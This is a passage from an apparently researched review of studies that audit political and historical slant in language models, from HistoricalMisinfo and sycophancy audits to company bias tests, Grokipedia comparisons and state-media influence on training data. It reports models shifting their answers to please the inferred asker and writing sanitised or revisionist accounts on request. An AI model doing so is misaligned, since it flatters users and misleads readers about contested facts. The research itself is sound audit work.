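ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

With X′ as the altered source, the drop is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

A small drop suggests that the summary omits the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues average the drop over up to three alterations, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

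They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. The two summaries in each pair differed only in whether they included a given fact. They measured success with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a random summary with it. Guessing gives 0.5. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four different language models, while the best alternative they tested, which looked for the fact in the summary, scored 0.640. When they altered an unrelated fact instead, single alterations scored barely above chance, so the result depends on which fact is altered.

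Rephrasing a fact in the source without changing its meaning can also make a summary less probable, if the summary repeats the original words. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect, the scores for single alterations fell from between 0.713 and 0.779 to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from shared wording. The alternatives it was compared with were also weak, since they used small models such as Qwen2.5-14B. A leading model from 2026 would probably do much better if asked directly whether a short summary mentions a cancelled meeting.

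Finding an omission is a separate step from working out which side it helps. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives a model judge a list of types of political bias, with a rule for working out the direction of each. Leaving out context, for instance, favours "the interpretation that the missing context would undermine". Summary B leaves out the fact that the company cancelled a meeting. That fact would undermine the idea that only the union's leaders were to blame, so omitting it favours the company. Neither the sentiment score nor the *Frame In, Frame Out* jury identifies which side an omission favours.

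Another approach compares interpretations, which is closer to measuring what readers take away than counting missing facts would be. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) checks whether each of 6,000 news previews, made up of a headline and an image, suggests a different understanding of the event from the one its full context supports. The open models it tested often failed to make this comparison.

Other projects classify omissions or search for them more widely. In *What's in the News?*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2023) proposed looking together for biased inclusion, omission and choice of sources, which earlier work had treated separately. In *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a model sorted omissions from 1,000 English and Chinese news articles into eight types, including leaving out who was responsible. *NewsLens* (2026) looks for facts that both progressive and conservative framings leave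 out, such as independent checks of casualty figures in news about Kashmir. This is useful because comparing two partisan accounts would not reveal such gaps, but the tests covered only 15 cases.

All of these methods need a way to decide which omissions matter. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) counts a missing perspective only when including it would be "substantively relevant", so someone still has to judge relevance. Karkehabadi and colleagues leave the choice of facts to the user, who can draw them from the original article when the text is a news summary. A chatbot's answer about what happened in Seattle in 1919 has no such source, so a researcher must first decide what a fair answer would contain, for example by writing a reference narrative.

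## Auditing how models describe contested events

Auditing a model means asking it many questions and looking for a pattern in the answers. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) audited how models describe 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual reference narrative, which follows mainstream scholarship, and a revisionist one, which follows a distortion that a government or ideological movement has promoted. They call the dataset HistoricalMisinfo.

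### Denial, sanitising and false balance

One of the events is the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Soviet Union and spread radiation across the Urals. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small accident. For every event, a model wrote prompts for 11 everyday tasks, such as answering a plain question or writing a museum label, a textbook passage or a social media post. Ortu and colleagues gave the 5,500 prompts to five models, and three model judges compared the answers with the two narratives.

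Each judge first decided whether an answer was closer to the factual account. If it wasn't, the judge scored it from 1 to 4. The sample sentences below are invented.

| Score | Type of answer | What it might say about Kyshtym |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denial | Stories of a radiation disaster in the Urals were foreign lies. |
| 2 | Sanitising | An industrial accident in 1957 led to some resettlement. |
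| 3 | False balance | Some describe a nuclear explosion, others a minor accident. |
| 4 | Mostly factual | A waste tank exploded and released radiation, perhaps with limited effects. |

The researchers then repeated the test with prompts that asked for the revisionist version. The table shows the share of answers that the judges did not place closer to the factual account.

| Model | Neutral prompt, majority of judges | Range across judges | Revisionism requested, majority | Range across judges |
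|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 7.9–18.1% | 83.9% | 75.0–91.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 8.3–28.2% | 80.7% | 71.6–89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 11.2–25.6% | 94.5% | 80.2–95.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 18.5–33.4% | 96.3% | 83.1–95.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 28.5–39.1% | 96.9% | 85.3–96.8% |

Under neutral prompts, very few of the non-factual answers were denials. Denials made up 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and 4.2% of Mistral-7B's, or roughly one in a thousand and one in 75 of all their answers. Most of the rest used sanitising or false balance, which a reader with no other source would struggle to notice. The non-factual rates also include answers that the judges later called mostly factual, which made up about a quarter of the total for Qwen3-32B.

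Some of the failures are factual errors rather than framing. One prompt asked for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident in 1957, without naming Kyshtym, and the model described a dam burst that killed hundreds of people. The label is false, but it doesn't repeat a story that any government has promoted. The model may have lacked information about Kyshtym, or the prompt may have given too little detail to identify the accident.

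Rates also varied by task. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and among the lowest for fact checks and textbook passages. Part of the high rate for debate arguments comes from the scale, because a score of 3 also covers answers that present opposing views when the prompt asks for them.

The rates of 81% to 97% measure prompted bias. A typical prompt was a request for a post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event, and the models mostly wrote one. There is a real risk that people could use the models to produce propaganda in bulk, but these rates are little evidence of what an ordinary user would read.

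The researchers chose five small and mid-sized models to keep costs down and comparisons fair. The smallest, Mistral-7B, did worst under neutral prompts. All five date from 2025 or earlier, and leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

### Who decides what the factual account is?

Ortu and colleagues wrote the reference narratives themselves, without professional historians and mostly from English-language or Western academic sources. They acknowledge that their choices about what to leave out of a narrative affect every score for that event. These choices may matter little for a well-documented atrocity, but they could decide the result for a dispute like the Eastmere strike. If Summary A were the factual account and a company press release the revisionist one, a judge might well mark Summary B as sanitised because it omits the pay freeze and the cancelled meeting. Summary A could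 fail for omitting the 4% offer if Summary B were the factual account instead.

The selection of events makes comparisons between countries unreliable. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, which leaves 79 events for the other 38 countries and regions. Iran has the highest rate of non-factual answers, but that rate is based on only one event.

The judges disagreed a good deal. One judge failed 8.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral prompts, and another failed 28.2%. The choice of judge also changed some of the comparisons between models, although Ortu and colleagues write that it changes only the absolute scores. Under neutral prompts, two judges rated GPT-4.1-mini as more factual than Qwen3-32B, and the third judge, Gemma 3, rated it as less factual. When the prompts requested revisionism, Gemma 3 rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini as the most compliant of the five models, while the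 other two judges rated them as the least compliant.

As a check, five people rated 30 of the answers, and the judges' majority matched theirs 86% of the time. But the judges labeled about 78% of all answers factual, so a judge that labeled every answer factual might have matched the people's ratings nearly as often.

### Choosing between national accounts

An auditor can offer a model two rival accounts of an event instead of designating one as true. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* for 109 events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, such as the First Opium War. Each prompt gave a neutral description and two national viewpoints, without labelling which country each came from. The model could pick either viewpoint, call both wrong or call both equally correct.

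| Model | US view | Chinese view | Both wrong | Both equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 10% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 5% | 43% |

These figures for disputes between the US and China come from only 14 events, with three runs each. A model's country of origin did not predict its choice. The Russian model GigaChat-Max also preferred the American view to the Soviet one, in 64% of cases. Asking for an unbiased answer changed little, but telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot made them choose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time.

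The models may have preferred the American statements because they were more accurate or better written, not because they were American. Salnikov and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the country from that of the content by adding country labels and swapping them, so that the American view appeared as China's. GPT-4o-mini then called both views wrong 43% of the time, up from 0%. They suggest that the models were confused, but "both wrong" is a reasonable answer when each view is attributed to the country that opposes it.

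Correct labels also had large effects. Naming the countries reduced GigaChat-Max's preference for the American view over the Chinese one from 71% to 14%, and the model then mostly answered that both were equally correct. An auditor using only one of these formats would have reported either a strong pro-American bias or hardly any.

### The question is part of the measurement

The results of any audit depend partly on the questions it asks. Three studies from 2026 examined how much, though they used questions about political opinions rather than accounts of events.

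*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) examines whether models answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. The researchers collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, they checked whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they also had the models state which answer the asker wanted to hear.

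| Who is asking | Questions with answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model reports that the asker wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One sentence about the asker moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican side. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models take an unidentified asker to be a researcher who expects liberal answers. When prompted to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the results. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if the introduction had no effect on the models.

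The study used the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A model could interpret this as a request to answer from a conservative viewpoint, in which case the shift is ordinary prompted bias. The models furthest to the left shifted furthest to the right (r = 0.80), which the study takes as a sign of accommodation. But it tested only six models, and the same correlation would appear if the sentence brought them all to a similar end point for any reason.

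The choice of questionnaire can change the result too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers on Smartvote, a Swiss online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, with their votes on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. On Smartvote, 66 models agreed most with parties of the left. Eight leading models also gave usable votes on the referendums, where they agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. These eight were 4 percentage points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre party on Smartvote, but 22 points closer to the Centre party on the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

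Barmettler concludes that the models favour progressive principles but become cautious about concrete policies. That may be right, but Smartvote's questions aren't very abstract (one proposes a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month). The referendums also covered different policies, so the topics could explain part of the shift. Resistance to change could explain another part. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Because the left-wing parties backed change more often, a model that rejects nearly everything will seem to disagree with the left.

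Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about ten political issues in the US, Britain and Australia, varying the wording of the questions, and scored the answers on a five-point scale. Loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", moved answers by an average of 0.74 points. Opposing premises, such as immigration's strain on public services or its contribution to growth, moved them by 1.14 points.

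The loaded terms changed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did so in less than 1%. Models can therefore be compared on their sensitivity to loaded words, and some current models have very little.

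The result for premises is harder to interpret because the two premises in the multiple-choice version were separate statements, so a model that agreed with every statement would seem to change sides. The result for loaded terms does not have this problem because the underlying question stayed the same.

The wording moved answers further towards the side that liberals tend to favour (0.74 points from the baseline) than towards the other side (0.23 points). Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite, with a shift to the right about eight times as large as the shift to the left. They argue that the leftward shift was small because the models already leaned left and had little room to move further. The larger leftward shift in the wording results makes that explanation less convincing, although the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

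### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts: five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. It counts five things as bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
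- refusing to answer without a valid reason

One-sided coverage is the form of bias closest to framing by emphasis and omission. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for bias from 0 (none) to 1. Among older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones.

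OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political responses are biased. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make opposing requests. In the Eastmere case, one prompt might ask for an essay defending the strikers and the other for an essay defending the company. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Separate measures recorded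 how often models mentioned opposing views and how often they refused.

The comparison wasn't quite equal because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), which tells them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic notes that system prompts can appreciably affect the result. To check the grading by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample too, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs. They differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but did not do what the prompt asked.

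Anthropic's test and HistoricalMisinfo reward opposite behaviour. Anthropic's test penalises a model that argues for one side and refuses to argue for the other, whereas HistoricalMisinfo penalises a model for writing the revisionist version on request. Both can be sensible, because Anthropic's test mostly covers policy disagreements and HistoricalMisinfo mostly covers documented facts, but an auditor has to decide whether the dispute over each event is about policy or fact.

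Anthropic has continued to use its test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% before the 2026 US elections, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises*.

### What outsiders make of these tests

Both companies have a commercial interest in good scores. A 2025 executive order requires companies doing business with the US government to supply chatbots free of political bias, although Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order partly defines bias by reference to the government's own positions. OpenAI's five categories serve as its definition of bias, although Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that the company never defines the term. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the reference answers that guided the grader, and used its own model to grade its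 own models.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, criticise the companies' tests for being proprietary and opaque, and for not asking people to rate the answers. The first charge is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate answers about 20 divisive issues. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of about equally and as much as possible.

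On a scale from 0 to 1, people on the liberal side of an issue gave GPT-5.4's default answers an average approval of 0.72, compared with 0.60 from people on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also received higher approval from liberals, while Grok's ratings were almost equal. When GPT-5.4 was told to give each side one short paragraph, approval was 0.69 among liberals and 0.68 among conservatives. Harrison (2025) describes an earlier Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant in models' answers.

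Approval is a sensible standard for disputes about values, which Stray and colleagues deliberately chose. It would work badly for Kyshtym, where an answer that pleased both sides might be what HistoricalMisinfo calls false balance.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, from the Center for AI Safety, challenges Anthropic's test more directly by comparing it with a separate score for framing. For this score, a judge rates how differently a model writes about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, including whether it adds caveats to only one.

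| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Symmetry of framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 82% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for consistency | 98% | 61.5% |

The two columns aren't on the same scale, since the framing score averages a three-point rating and the prompts differ, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 frames most subjects unfairly. But the last two rows show that training a small model on about 1,000 prompts can bring it close to a perfect score on Anthropic's test while leaving noticeable differences in framing. A score above 90% is good evidence that a model helps both sides, but much weaker evidence that it describes them in the same way.

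In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's method to 11 models in 16 languages. The failure rate again depended on the judge, ranging from 2.8% to 14.1% of pairs across the three used. The judges agreed much more on where the failures were, and gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics.

### What an audit has to vary

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's text more than the model, the language or the topic does, so an audit with one prompt per topic mostly measures the effect of the wording. Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where a model's neutral text falls between its own arguments for and against a policy. Only 12% of the variation between single texts came from the model, the language or the topic. The other 88% was between texts that differed only in how the prompt described the task, though some of that is probably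 noise, since their method was only moderately good at telling single arguments for a policy from arguments against it. On these figures, averaging over ten prompts would raise the share due to model, language and topic to about 58%, and averaging over a hundred would raise it to 93%.

An auditor should also vary the asker's stated politics, the type of task, the system prompt and the judge, and report the spread of results along with the average. For accounts of events, the auditor should vary the reference narratives too. Historians from rival traditions could each write a set, and the auditor could check whether the models rank in the same order against both. In the Eastmere case, someone sympathetic to the union would write one reference and someone sympathetic to the company would write the other.

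A result that keeps its direction through all of this can reasonably be treated as a property of the model. Mistral-7B's low ranking in HistoricalMisinfo partly meets this standard, since all three judges ranked it last under neutral prompts, but they used a single set of references. There is broader evidence, from several questionnaires and thousands of human raters, that most models' default answers lean liberal. However, this finding describes how the models answer Americans when the prompt doesn't state their politics, and adding one sentence about the asker can reverse the lean.

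## Slant in systems already in use

HistoricalMisinfo and the other audits tested models with prompts that researchers had written. Other researchers have looked at products already in public use: an encyclopedia written by a model, chatbots' answers about governments in different languages, and AI answers to questions about the news. They examined the texts and their sources, and none of them measured readers' beliefs. Their results can show that a product is slanted or unreliable, but not that it changed anyone's mind. (Experiments such as the one by Shu and colleagues suggest that slanted summaries can shift opinions slightly, but they used different texts.)

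### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk accuses of spreading left-wing propaganda. xAI's Grok model writes the articles, and users can only suggest changes. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, report that Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and has not reviewed users' suggestions since around April 2026. It gets much less traffic than Wikipedia, but other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its text can reach people who have never visited the site.

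Nearly every Grokipedia article has a Wikipedia article with the same title. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of Grokipedia derives closely from Wikipedia, but that pages on elected officials and controversial subjects differ more than others. Grokipedia also cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of links to sites such as Infowars and the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok was more likely to rewrite Wikipedia pages with many references and recent disputes between editors, and more often left the most popular pages unchanged.

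An average over the whole encyclopedia can miss slant on contested pages. Koch and Posztos found almost no average political shift across 98,013 biographies, but a clear shift to the right in the biographies of Republican politicians.

### Slant in the sources

The largest comparison measured the politics of the news outlets that each encyclopedia cites. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, matched 17,790 pairs of articles, starting from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in May 2026. An existing dataset rates news outlets from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and an article's score is the average rating of the outlets it cites:

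B = Σ mₖbₖ / Σ mₖ,

where bₖ is the rating of outlet k and mₖ is the number of times the article cites it. Suppose Wikipedia's article on the Eastmere strike cites a left-leaning paper rated −0.5 three times and a right-leaning paper rated 0.5 once. Its score is −0.25. If Grokipedia cites each paper twice, its score is 0, which is a shift of 0.25 to the right.

The article pairs fell into two groups, one with very similar texts and one with sharply different texts. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), 66% of the articles were in the more heavily rewritten group. Those articles tended to cite outlets further to the right than Wikipedia did, although most of the outlets still leaned left. The similar articles showed hardly any shift, partly because an article that copies Wikipedia's text will usually keep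 its sources too. But the method does not explain why the rewritten articles shifted right instead of left.

It is less clear which topics shifted most. The preprint's abstract, its results section and the university's press release all list religion and history, but the abstract adds politics, the results section adds languages and business, and the press release adds literature and art.

Yasseri and Mohammadi suggest that Grokipedia's creators might have chosen the shift deliberately, because it is concentrated in contested articles. A model could also produce this pattern without being instructed to, if it searched for new sources whenever it rewrote a page. The researchers couldn't test either explanation because they had no access to Grok's instructions.

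They also note that their method doesn't capture framing. It counts a right-leaning newspaper's plain report on how a strike ended the same as its editorial calling for a ban on strikes, and a writer can produce a slanted article from a balanced list of sources.

Grokipedia's articles are also harder to read, with an estimated US school grade level of 14.5, compared with 10.7 for Wikipedia. Grokipedia may therefore lack an advantage that GPT-4o's summaries had in the experiments on historical events, where they were easier to read than Wikipedia and readers remembered more of them. Grokipedia's articles have about 21 references per thousand words, compared with Wikipedia's 35, and are 22% longer on average. The phrase "several times longer" in the preprint's discussion section contradicts the preprint's own figures.

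### Slant in the sentences

*Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, January 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on six issues that divide Americans: abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles in both encyclopedias leaned left on average, but Grokipedia's scored further right on all six issues, and the difference was statistically significant on four.

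The finding that both encyclopedias lean left is weaker than it sounds. One sentence the classifier labelled left-leaning reports that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. Another gives a study's estimate that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce gun homicides by about 17%. These sentences don't take a side, though left-leaning newspapers may well print such facts more often. The classifier seems to detect which facts an article includes, which is relevant to emphasis framing. But a score of 0.5, the midpoint of its scale, doesn't mean that an account of gun control is neutral.

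Eibl and colleagues also compared the first 18% of each article, because people read on average only about 18% of the words on a web page. In these openings, the two encyclopedias gave similar prominence to left-leaning sentences, with an average gap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gap for right-leaning sentences was 0.28, and Grokipedia tended to place them higher. That average covers only six pairs of articles and depends heavily on one pair with a gap of 0.73. Without that pair, it would be about 0.19.

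Hadad and colleagues studied the opening sections of 374 pairs of articles in February 2026. A language model labelled each sentence for praise of the subject and for emphasis on conflict. Results for the two encyclopedias were broadly similar, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.65 depending on the topic and the label. The exceptions were mostly in US politics, where Grokipedia's articles on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene, among others, contained more praise and less emphasis on conflict.

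However, a correlation can't rule out slant. If Grokipedia added the same amount of praise to every article, the correlation with Wikipedia would be perfect. The paper's introduction reports that Grokipedia's framing is more conflict-oriented than Wikipedia's, but the results for the US political figures show the opposite.

Hadad and colleagues also mapped who supports or opposes whom in each article. More than three-quarters of the people and organisations they examined had nearly the same position in both encyclopedias. Grok therefore seems to have kept most of Wikipedia's account of events but changed the evaluative language about particular people.

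### Slant on politicians' pages

Two later studies covered many more politicians. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared pages on 1,394 members of government from around the world. Four model judges (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated every page from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). They rated 39% of Grokipedia's pages as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's, and the bias was more often for the politician than against.

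The four judges differed greatly in strictness. Claude rated 25% of pages neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. All four gave the same rating to only 24% of pages. Much of the gap between the encyclopedias comes from Claude's ratings. Without them, the shares of biased pages would be about 24% for Grokipedia and 18% for Wikipedia. But all four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although Grok was rating pages that Grok models had written.

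The four judges could share a bias, so Vlahos and colleagues go too far when they conclude from Grok's ratings that the slant must be in the text and not in the judges. Audits have found that most models lean liberal by default. The judges may also share a standard of neutrality learned from Wikipedia. The prompt's definition of neutrality drew on Wikipedia's policy. The researchers removed that definition for a sample of 100 pairs and got nearly the same ratings, but models trained on all of Wikipedia might apply its standards without instruction. Nobody has checked the ratings against human ones.

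Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician with experts' scores for their party on nine aspects of ideology to see whom each encyclopedia favours. Grokipedia's pages were rated 0.221 points more favourable for politicians whose party was one standard deviation further right on economics, while economic ideology made no significant difference on Wikipedia. Pages on politicians whose party was more supportive of LGBT equality were rated slightly less favourable on Grokipedia (−0.095) and slightly more favourable on Wikipedia (0.077). Party ideology and differences between the judges together explained 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

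Koch and Posztos compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia pages of 1,614 US politicians five days after the November 2026 midterm elections. Their classifier estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A page's lean is the first probability averaged over its sentences, minus the average of the second. In one example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill banning abortion after a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The estimated probability that the author supports conservatives is close to 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and close to 1 for Grokipedia's.

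In February 2026, Grokipedia's page leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The average shift was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats. Koch and Posztos explain the difference by how liberal or conservative each politician is. For the 1,022 politicians with a record of votes in Congress, they used a standard score calculated from those votes, which runs roughly from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). As the score rises by one unit, a page's lean rises by 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as much. The difference between the encyclopedias is

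shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score.

A conservative with a score of 0.6 therefore moves about 0.20 to the right, and a liberal with a score of −0.6 moves about 0.07 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum "rather than favoring a party".

Their formula also shows a general shift to the right. A politician exactly in the centre shifts 0.067 to the right, and the shift reaches zero only at a score of about −0.3, well to the left of centre. Grokipedia seems both to exaggerate the differences between politicians and to shift most of them to the right.

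The study found no sign that Grokipedia favours Musk's political allies. Republicans in races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races where it spent nothing. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing a position. DeWine's opposition to abortion is a fact about him, and the classifier would rate an article that describes more of its subject's positions as leaning further in their direction, even if every sentence were neutral. But "pro-life" is also the label that opponents of abortion choose for themselves, so the sentence probably combines extra information with favourable wording. The result also holds for the pairs of pages closest in length, so greater length alone doesn't explain it.

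### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

| Study | Material | Sign of slant | Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | 17,790 pairs of much-edited articles | Ratings of the news outlets cited | Sources further right in rewritten articles; most still lean left |
| Eibl and colleagues | 6 pairs on contested US issues | Classifier trained on newspapers | Further right on all six; both lean left overall |
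| Hadad and colleagues | 374 pairs of opening sections | A model's labels for praise and conflict | Similar overall; more praise for several figures on the US right |
| Vlahos and colleagues | 1,394 pairs on members of government | Neutrality ratings by four model judges | Less neutral; more favourable to the economic right |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 pairs on US politicians | Classifier for the author's apparent sympathies | Further right for conservatives, further left for the most liberal |

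All five studies found at least some shift to the right relative to Wikipedia, using very different methods. That agreement is better evidence than any single measure, since a flaw in the outlet ratings, for example, would not affect the judges' scores. The slant has also lasted. Grokipedia's politician pages shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in its first version to 6,500 in the one Vlahos and colleagues studied, and Koch and Posztos found almost the same shift for the same Republicans in February and November 2026.

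The studies conflict on how Grokipedia treats the left. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, pages on socially liberal politicians should be flattering too, but Vlahos and colleagues found them slightly less favourable than others. This may be because one study covers governments around the world and the other covers only US politicians. Another possible explanation is that Grokipedia's pages on Democrats mix sympathetic sentences with critical ones, since they contain more liberal-sounding language and, to almost the same extent, more conservative-sounding language. Such a mix would leave the average lean unchanged without making the pages neutral.

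These comparisons don't show which encyclopedia is fairer. Wikipedia may have its own slant, and if it leans left, an article further to the right could be more balanced. The weaker sourcing is a problem whichever way the articles lean.

### From state media to a model's answers

Grokipedia's slant could come from xAI's instructions, the sources Grok retrieves or its training data, and outsiders can't tell which. Researchers have traced another kind of slant from training data to chatbots' answers. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) argues that governments that control their country's media already influence what chatbots write, even without influence over the companies that build them. This would be latent bias, because users encounter it when they ask ordinary questions. The paper reports six studies, most of them about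 China.

The first study looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models. The researchers searched its Chinese documents for five-word sequences that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total, 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Many copies come from outside official outlets. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrases passing through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text.

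Developers could have filtered this material out, so the second study tested whether commercial models had learned it. The researchers gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed them correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from general web text. The phrases were therefore very probably in the training data, though perhaps in reposts or in articles criticising them.

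The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions asked in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In answer to one question, the original model called China autocratic and the retrained model called it democratic.

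Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect, according to Princeton SPIA, so additional Chinese text alone doesn't explain the result. The change also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models again, using the same questions in Chinese and English. Some questions were written by the researchers and others came from real users' prompts. In a blind comparison, nine human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Answers to questions about Russia and North Korea showed a similar pattern.

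The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each has a national language with at least 70% of its speakers living there, so most text in that language probably comes from that country. The researchers asked about each country's government in the national language and in English, then compared the difference between the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free the press, the more the national-language answers favoured the government relative to the English ones. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference, and in some the national-language answers were slightly less favourable.

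### Which steps show a cause

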